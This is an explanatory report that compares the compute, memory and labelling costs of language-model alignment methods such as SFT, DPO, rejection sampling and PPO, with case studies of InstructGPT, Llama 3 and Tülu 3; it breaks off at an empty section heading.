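# How the compute cost of alignment methods shapes who can afford to align models

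## What alignment training consists of and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and developers build one in stages. The later stages, called alignment, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines to help with harmful requests. The computing costs of alignment methods differ by a factor of ten or more, so cost affects whether start-ups and university groups can align a model well, or only the few companies with the largest data centres.

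In pretraining, the first stage, developers run billions or trillions of passages of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) more accurately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

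Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to make a model follow its developers' and users' intentions and avoid harm. Imitation partly achieves this, but judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a perfect one. Three families of methods let developers train on such judgements.

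Offline preference methods train on a fixed set of preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which is better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, while a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, is used to keep the trained model from drifting too far. The model generates no new answers during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most used of these methods. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert credits it with lowering the barrier to entry for post-training, since it needs less compute and is easier to get working. Lambert also gives the usual reason for suspecting that offline methods have a lower performance ceiling, which is that the answers in the pairs come from other models or from earlier versions of the same one.

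In rejection sampling, the model generates several new answers to each prompt. A reward model, usually trained on preference pairs, scores them. The developer then trains the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, exactly as in SFT.

In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the current model writes a batch of answers, called rollouts, a reward model scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. The older algorithm, PPO, also trains a second network to predict scores, while the newer GRPO compares several rollouts for the same prompt instead of training one. Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, no reward model is necessary, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because the current model writes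 the answers, online RL can reinforce behaviour that no existing dataset contains. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) identify this ability as what DPO gives up in return for its low cost.

Three claims about the effects of these costs need testing against cases. The first is that expensive methods concentrate the capacity for safety in large laboratories. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) lists computing cost among the practical limits on wide adoption of RL. The second is that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, would settle for weaker methods because they have smaller budgets. That would matter more than the same choice at a closed company, because nobody can recall an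 open-weight model after release. The third is that a developer in a race may decline to pay the alignment tax, which is any extra cost of an aligned model compared with an unaligned one, even if it has the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar but more general pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

All of this assumes that the costs are large, and that they are costs of alignment. Neither is obvious until someone does the sums.

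### Counting operations

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. When a model with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. Learning from the token also requires a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about 4N more. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out both estimates, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used them to calculate the compute used to train a range of models.

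Both papers leave out the compute used by attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones. The GPT-3 paper put it at typically under 10% of the total. Attention compute grows with the length of the text, and by the formula in the scaling paper it would match the 2N term at a length of twelve times the model's width. That is about 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096, which is common in models with eight billion parameters. The omission does no harm for short answers, but it makes the rules somewhat underestimate the compute for long chains of reasoning.

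This example uses a model of 8 billion parameters, a reward model of the same size, and 50,000 prompts with answers of 500 tokens each. It assumes a single pass through the data and leaves out prompt tokens. One answer per prompt comes to 25 million tokens. For a model with N parameters, each token takes about 2N operations in a forward pass and 6N in a training step, which here is 16 billion and 48 billion.

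| Method | Sum | Operations | Multiple of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25 million tokens × 6N | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| DPO | 50 million × 6N for training, plus 50 million × 2N for the reference model (2.4 + 0.8) | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 |
| Rejection sampling, 16 samples | 400 million × 2N for generating, the same for scoring, plus 25 million × 6N for training on the best answers (6.4 + 6.4 + 1.2) | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
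| Online RL, 16 samples, no score-predicting network | 400 million × 2N each for generating, scoring and the reference model, plus 400 million × 6N for training (6.4 + 6.4 + 6.4 + 19.2) | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 32 |

*The figures in parentheses are in units of 10¹⁸ operations.*

Rejection sampling and online RL use the same compute to generate and score answers. Rejection sampling then discards the fifteen answers that did not score highest, while online RL trains on them too. Adding a score-predicting network of the same size, as in PPO, would take another 8N per token and bring the total to 6.4 × 10¹⁹. Replacing the reward model with a program would reduce compute by 6.4 × 10¹⁸.

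The DPO figure leaves out the compute for making and labelling the pairs, which can exceed the figure itself. If the developer makes the pairs in-house by generating 16 samples per prompt, scoring them all and pairing the best with the worst, generating and scoring take 1.28 × 10¹⁹ operations. The total is then 1.6 × 10¹⁹, which is higher than for rejection sampling. Other ways of making pairs take less compute. Lambert describes how the developers of SmolLM 3, a small open model, took the preferred answers from a model of 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model of 0.6 billion. This method needs no scoring because the larger model's answer is always labelled as preferred, and at the scale of the example, generating the answers would add about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A developer who downloads a public set of pairs adds none. DPO's reputation for needing little compute therefore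 holds mainly for people who can use answers and judgements that somebody else's larger model has produced.

A single total also doesn't show what the operations were for. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, ran GRPO on small models under fixed budgets and split each budget into generating, updating and scoring. In runs on a 3-billion-parameter model with simple rule-based rewards, training reward was highest when about 72% of the operations went to updates. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model graded the reasoning step by step, that share fell to about 44%. The share fell because the grader used part of the budget, and they do not conclude that such models need less learning. Their experiments cover only one model family and mathematical problems, so the percentages will not carry over to other settings, though the same way of dividing the budget can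 be used there.

### From operations to chip time

Developers rent chips by the hour, and a chip performs far fewer operations in an hour of generating text than in an hour of training. A model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and for every token the chip has to fetch all the parameters from memory. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, reads in about five milliseconds. In that time the chip's arithmetic units could process about 300 tokens, but when the model is generating a single answer they process only one. In training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can fetch the parameters once and process thousands of tokens together.

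Generating many answers at once recovers part of the loss, because one fetch serves them all. But answers differ in length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *EfficientRollout* that the short ones finish early, the batch shrinks, and a few long answers delay everything else while most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that the first processor to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

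In *RollPacker* (2025), generating answers of up to 16,000 tokens took about 70% of each GRPO step for a 14-billion-parameter model, while scoring took 5–13% and updating 21–23%. By the rules above, updating needs three times as many operations as generating, but it took less than a third of the time, so generation was nearly ten times slower per operation. Kim and colleagues also measured a generation share of nearly 70%. *History Rhymes* reports higher shares of 84% for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model at the same maximum length, and over 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more. *SortedRL* (2026) predicts that the share will grow further as models train on longer, multi-step tasks.

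In the worked example, scoring an answer takes exactly as many operations as generating it. Scoring takes less time, though, because the reward model reads the finished answer in one forward pass, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats the scoring time as negligible.

Better software will reduce some of this inefficiency, although each token will still depend on the one before it. Kim and colleagues use a compressed copy of the model to predict several tokens ahead, which the full model then checks all at once. This cuts generation time by up to 24.2% and the time for the whole training step by up to 15.6%. Besta and colleagues point out that scoring can begin on finished answers while longer ones are still being generated, so generation need not take up as much of the total time as it does in simple systems.

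Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining and SFT use 15–35% of a chip's peak speed. For RL they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, which suggests that these figures are rough. At 25% for SFT and 10% for online RL, on the H800 chips used in their calculation, the SFT run in the example takes about 1.4 GPU-hours and the RL run about 108. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) The RL run therefore takes about 80 times as much chip time as the SFT run, although it needs only 32 times as many operations.

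At their rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, though, the RL run costs only $160 to $320, which almost any organisation could pay. Costs become serious when long answers are combined with a large model. Answers of 16,000 tokens instead of 500 multiply the cost by 32, to between $5,000 and $10,000. A model of 400 billion parameters multiplies it by another 50, to roughly $250,000 to $500,000 for one pass through 50,000 prompts.

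### Memory and the smallest workable machine

A team with few chips can let a run take longer, but it cannot use a method whose models do not fit in memory. Whether they fit depends more on the number of model copies than on the number of operations.

Training a model takes far more memory per parameter than running it. In a common setup, a frozen parameter takes 2 bytes and a trainable one about 16, because the chip must also store a more precise copy of the parameter, its gradient (how the parameter should change) and two running averages that steady the updates. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 16 gigabytes if frozen and 128 if trainable. SFT uses one trainable model, so it needs 128 gigabytes. DPO adds a frozen reference model, which brings the total to 144. Online RL that also uses a reward model needs 160, and PPO, which trains a second network, needs 288. SFT fits on two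 80-gigabyte chips, while PPO needs at least four.

Online RL also needs memory for the answers being generated. The chip keeps a cache of intermediate results for each rollout. By the formula of Besta and colleagues, this cache takes about a quarter of a gigabyte at 500 tokens and over 8 gigabytes at 16,000 for a typical 8-billion-parameter model with standard attention, though many newer designs shrink it. *NgramRL* (2026) describes GPU memory during RL as already so saturated that adding even a small helper model to speed up generation becomes a problem.

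To save memory, developers can compress frozen models or run them on separate, cheaper machines. In DPO, they can also compute the reference model's outputs once, store them and unload the model. Lambert puts this reduction at half of peak memory, which fits a setup where the parameters take up most of the memory. In the count above, the optimizer's records take up most of it, so the reduction is closer to a ninth. The biggest reduction comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, cutting the 128 gigabytes to little more than 16. LoRA reduces the number of operations much less. Wilhelm and Kao, who used it throughout, estimate that an update still takes at least 85% as many operations as one without it. With LoRA, a single chip can be enough for methods that would otherwise need a small cluster, if the developer can wait longer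 for training to finish.

### Four bills

Everything so far belongs to one bill, the compute for the final run that produced the released model. Developers pay three others.

Development compute goes on trials, failed runs and tuning before the final run. Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to other research computing. The estimates have wide error bars, and MiniMax's share drops to 12.2% without its video models. They also cover pretraining as well as post-training, so they do not show what fraction of alignment work is trial and error.

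Development compute matters for the concentration claim because companies behind the frontier might avoid some of it. They can learn from published work which ideas succeed, or train on the outputs of stronger models, and so skip many experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their figures. MiniMax's higher share fits it, but Z.ai's share does not, and with only three companies to compare, they rightly leave the question open.

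Developers also pay for data and labelling, which includes writing prompts and example answers and having people compare outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training "highly labour-intensive" and only moderately compute-intensive, though it adds that synthetic data is reducing the labour. Lambert notes that a frontier model now does the judging in most popular preference datasets. Replacing annotators with a model shifts the cost from labelling to compute, or to whoever trained the judge, so a fall in one cost does not necessarily mean that alignment has become cheaper overall.

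Salaries are another cost. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of the same two Chinese companies' accounts, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research and development compute in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Staff cost these companies a third to two-fifths as much as research compute, counting all employees and not just those who work on alignment. A small team can easily spend more on staff than on compute. The RL run in the worked example costs a few hundred dollars in chip time, and an engineer who can keep such a run stable may cost more than that per day.

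### Capability and safety on the same bill

The cost of online RL does not show what the training was for. The method became widespread as a way to make models follow human preferences, but Srivastava and Aggarwal describe how developers now apply the same techniques to mathematics and programming. The term "alignment" now covers both uses. Besta and colleagues, for example, write of "aligning" language models "with reasoning standards", by which they mean making them better at solving problems.

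Capability training enables a model to do more, while safety training makes it less likely to cause harm, for instance by teaching it to refuse a request for help with a weapon. Both can use the same algorithm with different prompts and rewards. GRPO is capability training when the prompts are equations and a program checks the solutions, and safety training when the prompts are dangerous requests and a reward model favours refusal. Some alignment training fits neither label neatly, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, which makes it both easier to control and a better product.

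When capability and safety training share a run, capability training is likely to take most of the compute because its answers are longer. If half the prompts are math problems with 16,000-token answers and half are harmful requests with 500-token replies, safety training accounts for 3% of the compute.

Post-training costs have grown largely because of work on capabilities. Besta and colleagues say that training leading reasoning models takes millions of GPU-hours, and cite OpenAI's statement that it increased RL compute by another order of magnitude to develop o3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. A developer's large RL budget is therefore weak evidence that safety is expensive. Wilhelm and Kao ask researchers to report how much compute they used for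 generating, updating and scoring, which would help but still wouldn't show what the prompts were for.

Shared methods also affect the marginal cost of safety. A company that already runs online RL for mathematics and code has the chips, software and engineers it needs, so it can add safety prompts for little more than the price of the extra tokens. A developer without such a system would have to pay for all of it, including trial runs, for safety alone.

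## InstructGPT and Llama 3: why a large developer chose the cheaper methods

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions, provides an early measure of how much compute online RL needs, with little of the later training on mathematics and code included. Two years later, Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model with about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3 had needed. For post-training, Meta tried the same RL algorithm used for InstructGPT but chose rejection sampling and DPO instead. Both models are long out of date, but Meta's choice is still relevant to the claim about open-weight developers, because Meta was one and could have afforded online RL.

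### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. For the first, ordinary SFT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts, going through the set 16 times.

The contractors then ranked answers. For each of 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine answers in order, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model. Training fits its score for each answer, r, to a simple rule about people's choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

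probability that people prefer answer a to answer b = σ( r(a) − r(b) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The loss for each pair is −log σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where a is the answer the contractor preferred.

In the third step, OpenAI ran PPO on another 31,000 prompts. These needed no human labels because the reward model scored the outputs in place of the contractors.

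### PPO, one batch at a time

Lambert lists four networks that PPO uses: the model being trained, called the policy; the reference model, which for InstructGPT was the SFT model; the reward model; and a network that predicts scores, usually called the value function.

Once the reward model has scored a batch of the policy's answers, the developer subtracts from each score a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which for each token is

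β · log( probability under the policy / probability under the reference )

If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference did, the penalty is 0.69β. The sum of these logarithms, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is necessary because the reward model learned from the answers of earlier models and is unreliable on text very different from those answers. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards answers that score well but read badly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty also keeps the model from narrowing to a few high-scoring answers.

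A single score for a 300-token answer doesn't show which tokens helped, so the value function predicts the final score at each token from the text so far. If the prediction rises after a token, that token probably helped. The advantage, A, is the difference between the actual result and the value function's prediction. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer estimates the advantages once per batch and then uses them to train both the policy and the value function, the latter by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

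The policy update should make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Maximizing ρA directly would, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) warns, change the policy far too much in one go. PPO therefore maximizes a clipped version, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) writes out in full:

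min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a helpful token had a probability of 10% when the policy generated it. Raising the probability to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further has no added benefit. For a harmful token that also started at 10%, there is no added benefit to lowering the probability below 8%. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the correction at full strength when an update has moved a probability the wrong way. If the helpful token has fallen to 7%, the unclipped term is smaller, so raising the probability still increases the objective.

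Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it ends up from the reference model over the whole run. Clipping also saves compute by letting the developer take several update steps on the same answers, which are slow to generate, before discarding them. PPO itself began as a way to save compute. Its predecessor, TRPO, solved a constrained optimization problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* calls highly inefficient and hard to apply at large scale.

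OpenAI reduced compute further by giving the 175-billion-parameter policy a reward model and a value function of only 6 billion parameters each. Ouyang and colleagues say that this saved a lot of compute, and that training a full-size reward model could be unstable. By the earlier counting rules, four full-size networks would need about 3.5 trillion operations per token, compared with 1.8 trillion when two of them are small. So even OpenAI, which had the compute to train GPT-3, did not run the textbook version of PPO in 2022.

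### What OpenAI paid and what it got

Ouyang and colleagues report their compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. PPO used about 12 times as much compute as SFT and 1.6% as much as pretraining.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment is cheap relative to pretraining, even with data collection and experimental runs included, though they gave no figure for either. Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models* that the published numbers leave out human labelling. Labelling was evidently a constraint, since OpenAI saved money by having most comparisons judged by just one contractor each.

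The 1.6% share also applies only to a company that has already paid for pretraining. A university group that downloads a base model pays nothing for pretraining but must still cover the full cost of PPO. At the chip speed and rental prices of the RL run in the earlier worked example, 60 petaflop/s-days takes about 14,600 GPU-hours and costs $22,000 to $44,000. Many groups could raise that, but memory is a harder limit. With the same memory per parameter as in that example, the four networks fill about 3.3 terabytes, so the run needs at least 41 chips with 80 gigabytes each, working together, not counting the memory for generated answers.

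OpenAI got a large improvement in return. Its contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues inferred that aligning existing models was a better use of additional money at that point than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers brought. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the result does not merely reflect the tastes of those who had. The test prompts came mostly from customers already using early InstructGPT models, but the preference also held on prompts written for GPT-3.

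InstructGPT improved mostly at following instructions. When summarizing or answering questions about a given text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the advantage disappeared without that request, and tests of social bias showed no significant gain. The model trained only with SFT was the least toxic, though contractors liked its continuations least. During training, OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user, and the finished model would usually comply with a harmful request. The figure of 60 petaflop/s-days therefore covers alignment in the broad sense and is weak evidence of how much compute it takes to make a model refuse such requests.

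PPO also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RL updates, and the figure of 60 petaflop/s-days is for this version. Ouyang and colleagues call the loss an alignment tax and worry that developers may not adopt a technique whose tax is high, which is also the reasoning behind the third claim.

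### Six rounds at Meta

Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pretraining the model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and that Meta ran its post-training procedure for six rounds.

1. Annotators talked to several of the current models and compared two answers to each prompt, each from a different model. They marked how strongly they preferred one and could edit it to make it better still.
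2. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far, leaving out pairs in which the answers were about equally good.
3. The best model from the previous round wrote between 10 and 30 new answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on the chosen answers, along with a large amount of synthetic data and a little written by people.
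5. It then ran DPO, mainly on the newest preference pairs.

At each training stage Meta also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings.

Meta's process cost more than the cheapest use of DPO, in which a team downloads a public set of preference pairs and trains on it once. Within each round, Meta trained offline on a fixed set of pairs. Between rounds, annotators judged new answers from the latest models, so the data stayed close to what the model in training would write. Meta cites this closeness as a benefit of using the newest pairs. These new judgments provided part of the benefit of online RL, but required more annotation.

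### What best-of-n selection can achieve

Step 3 is rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, with no standard implementation. Researchers have studied its selection step more closely under the name best-of-n, where n is the number of answers drawn from the original model. Used on its own, best-of-n multiplies the compute needed for every reply from a deployed model. Rejection sampling uses that extra compute once, in training, and the model then learns to write answers like the selected ones at the first attempt.

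Selecting answers changes the distribution they come from, and the drift is easy to calculate. Sort all possible answers to a prompt by score and give each a position u between 0 and 1. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n lands at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which crowds towards 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and it works out at

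log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. Researchers long used this as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the model hardly ever writes the same answer twice. When there are few possible answers it can be far too high. If a model can only answer yes or no and does each half the time, the true drift never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

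They also proved that the best of n answers scores higher than a single answer from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

| Answers per prompt | Drift, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 30 | 2.43 | 96.8% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The gains from sampling more answers shrink quickly. Going from 10 answers to 30 triples the compute needed for generating and scoring, and adds at most six percentage points to the win rate. Going from 30 to 100 more than triples the compute again and adds about two points. Meta's range of 10 to 30 is where the gains level off. The win rate is also based on the reward model's own scores, and more samples increase the chance of picking an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

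Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-n gained more reward per unit of drift than RL with a KL penalty. But large drifts take a lot of compute with best-of-n. Since drift grows with the logarithm of n, a drift of 10 would take about 60,000 answers per prompt, whereas RL can get there through many small updates. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when the original model's typical answers have become rare. That bound is n − 1 − log n, or about 26 for 30 answers, so selection can remove a lot of variety even when the usual measure of drift is modest.

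Repeating the process gets around much of this. If a model learned to imitate its own best-of-30 answers perfectly, taking the best of 30 from the new model would be the same as taking the best of 900 from the old one, but would use 60 samples in total instead of 900. Meta's rounds only approximated this, because the reward model and the data changed each time and no model imitates perfectly. Still, the same compounding is why six rounds with 30 answers each are worth far more than one round with 180.

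Selection can only pick from responses the model already writes. If a model declines a dangerous request half of the time, four samples will include a refusal 94% of the time, and a reward model that favours refusals will score it highest. If the model declines once in a thousand attempts, 30 samples will include a refusal only 3% of the time. The developer then has to supply refusals from elsewhere, through SFT or preference pairs.

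### Deriving DPO from the same objective as PPO

PPO looks for the policy π that maximizes the average of

r(y) − β · log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

over its own answers y, where π₀ is the reference model and all probabilities are for a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution q by reweighting the reference model's answers according to their reward:

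q(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q into the objective turns it into β·log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from q. The first term does not depend on π, and the subtracted term is smallest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals q. So q is the best policy, and a small β lets it move further from the reference model to gain reward.

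Nobody can compute q directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already 10⁵⁰ different answers of ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(y) = β · log( q(y)/π₀(y) ) + β · log Z

The Bradley–Terry rule depends only on the difference between two rewards, r(a) − r(b). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. What remains is a formula for people's preferences that contains only the policy and the reference model. Putting the model in training in place of q, and applying the same loss as for a reward model, gives the DPO loss for a pair in which people preferred a to b:

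−log σ( β · log( π(a)/π₀(a) ) − β · log( π(b)/π₀(b) ) )

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value Meta used, the loss falls to 0.44 if training makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the other answer one-twentieth as likely. Over a 300-token answer, a factor of 20 requires changing the probability of each token by only about 1%.

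DPO needs no separate reward model because the language model in effect serves as its own, with β·log(π/π₀) as the score. Each training step raises the probability of a and lowers that of b, and the step is larger when the implied scores rank b above a. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. Meta had to train a separate reward model anyway, for rejection sampling.

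DPO and PPO thus aim at the same optimum, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that DPO reaches it from a limited set of pairs. One known problem is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls faster. Lambert notes that the lost probability may then go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Meta added a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, partly to prevent this. It also excluded formatting tokens from the loss, because they appear in both answers and the loss would raise and lower their probability at once. Without this exclusion, the model tended to repeat itself or stop abruptly.

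### Why Meta passed over PPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. The paper gives no figures for the comparison, so we don't know how much effort Meta put into tuning PPO. That effort matters because Lambert counts several controlled studies in which DPO performed slightly worse. Elsewhere, Meta explains that it wanted a simple procedure and considered RL algorithms less stable and harder to scale.

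Compute was one of the reasons, but Meta could almost certainly have afforded PPO. Suppose it had run PPO on a million prompts, with twenty 300-token answers to each and all four networks at the full 405 billion parameters. By the counting rules, this would have taken 4.9 × 10²² operations, or 0.13% of pretraining. Because generation is slower, it might have taken a third of a percent of pretraining's chip time. At rental prices, the run would cost $200,000 to $400,000, which is too much for most university groups but a tiny part of Meta's budget.

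A rich developer still has reasons to prefer a method that uses less compute. Tuning requires many runs, and lighter runs let the developer fit more of them into the same budget and the same few weeks before a deadline. Lambert argues for DPO on these grounds, saying that it lets developers test changes to the data quickly and that the data often matter more than the algorithm. Training instability also remains a problem with a larger budget.

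Meta could afford RL but chose DPO for Llama 3, so a developer's choice of a cheap method does not by itself show that it could not afford a better one. The number of open-weight models from that period that used DPO is therefore weaker evidence for the second claim, since some of their makers may also have been able to afford RL. Large online RL runs have since returned, especially for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose training Türkoğlu describes.

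### The same base model on a smaller budget

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, post-trained the same Llama 3.1 base models with far fewer resources. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried rejection sampling, which Meta had used in every round, but dropped it because the gains were minimal for the compute it took.

Their explanation is that publicly available models were often poor judges of which candidate answer was best. Results were much better when the original answer from the dataset was kept among the candidates, which suggests that many of the newly selected answers were worse than the ones they replaced. Meta, by contrast, had trained its reward model on successive rounds of human comparisons between its own models. The win rates in the table above assume that the scores are right, and with a poor judge the same 30 samples improve the result much less.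 A method that needs little compute can therefore still favour a large developer, because it depends on annotation that a small team can't afford.

DPO suited the smaller budget better. In a comparison on the same prompts, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time for similar average scores. Lambert and colleagues say that more tuning might have raised PPO's results, but with limited resources they used DPO for most of their preference experiments. The DPO run for their final 8-billion-parameter model took 80 GPU-hours, and the one for the 70-billion-parameter model took about 1,200. At the same rental prices, the larger run costs less than $4,000.

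They kept PPO for RLVR, but at 405 billion parameters they hit a compute limit that Meta had not. The run used 256 GPUs, with a value function of only 8 billion parameters to save compute, much as OpenAI had done. Each step took about 550 seconds of generation and 1,500 seconds of training. They stopped after 75 steps because of compute constraints, while scores on a mathematics test were still rising. If the stages ran one after another, those steps took about 11,000 GPU-hours, or $17,000 to $33,000. This is much better evidence that a developer was priced out than a preference for DPO would be, because the team had chosen the expensive method, could see it working and had to stop.

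The run they cut short trained the model only on mathematics problems. The 405-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests was 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after RLVR. Meta's own version averaged 86.8, and at the two smaller sizes Tülu 3 scored at least 10 points higher than Meta's models. The team used these tests to guide development and had no unseen safety test, so Tülu 3's scores may be somewhat inflated. These limited results suggest that the shortage of compute somewhat reduced Tülu 3's skill at mathematics but had little or no effect on its safety.

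## Experiments that compare online and offline training: what the cheaper method loses

In the Tülu 3 project, PPO took about 14 times as much machine time as DPO for similar average scores. But the team had few resources for tuning PPO, so its comparison doesn't show how much quality a developer loses by training offline. Other researchers have tested this under tighter controls, and a few measured safety as well as general quality.

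### Which stages the GPU-hours cover

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2023) compares PPO with an offline method called conditional alignment, using each to train an 8-billion-parameter model. A reward model scores existing answers, and the developer inserts each score just before its answer. The language model learns through ordinary SFT to write answers that match the stated score, and after training the developer always asks for a high one.

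PPO took 730 GPU-hours on A100 chips and conditional alignment took 65. The 65 hours include generating and scoring answers. Both figures seem to leave out SFT and reward model training, which both methods need.

The ratio of 11 is probably too high for a model of this size. Hu and colleagues spread PPO over 12 machines with eight chips each to find problems that would arise with models of around 70 billion parameters. Parts of the system had to wait for one another, and the researchers say they had not fully optimized it. GPT-4 rated the two models about equally helpful on 160 test prompts, giving conditional alignment 7.06 out of 10 and PPO 7.02. The researchers did not test safety.

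*Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 240 GPU-hours for PPO and 70 for DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The 70 hours cover only DPO training. To make the preference pairs, the SFT model first had to write eight answers to each prompt, which took 73 GPU-hours with fast generation software and 180 with a standard library, bringing DPO to 143 or 250 hours. PPO therefore took 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as DPO with the fast software, but slightly fewer with the standard library. SFT and the reward model took another 18.5 hours for either method.

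Mao and colleagues call these figures rough records. Their PPO model did worse than their DPO model, which they attribute to unstable training and to their version of PPO learning only from the best of several answers. The hours are consistent with the earlier operation counts, in which DPO saved compute mainly for teams that could use somebody else's preference pairs.

### Comparing the methods at equal drift

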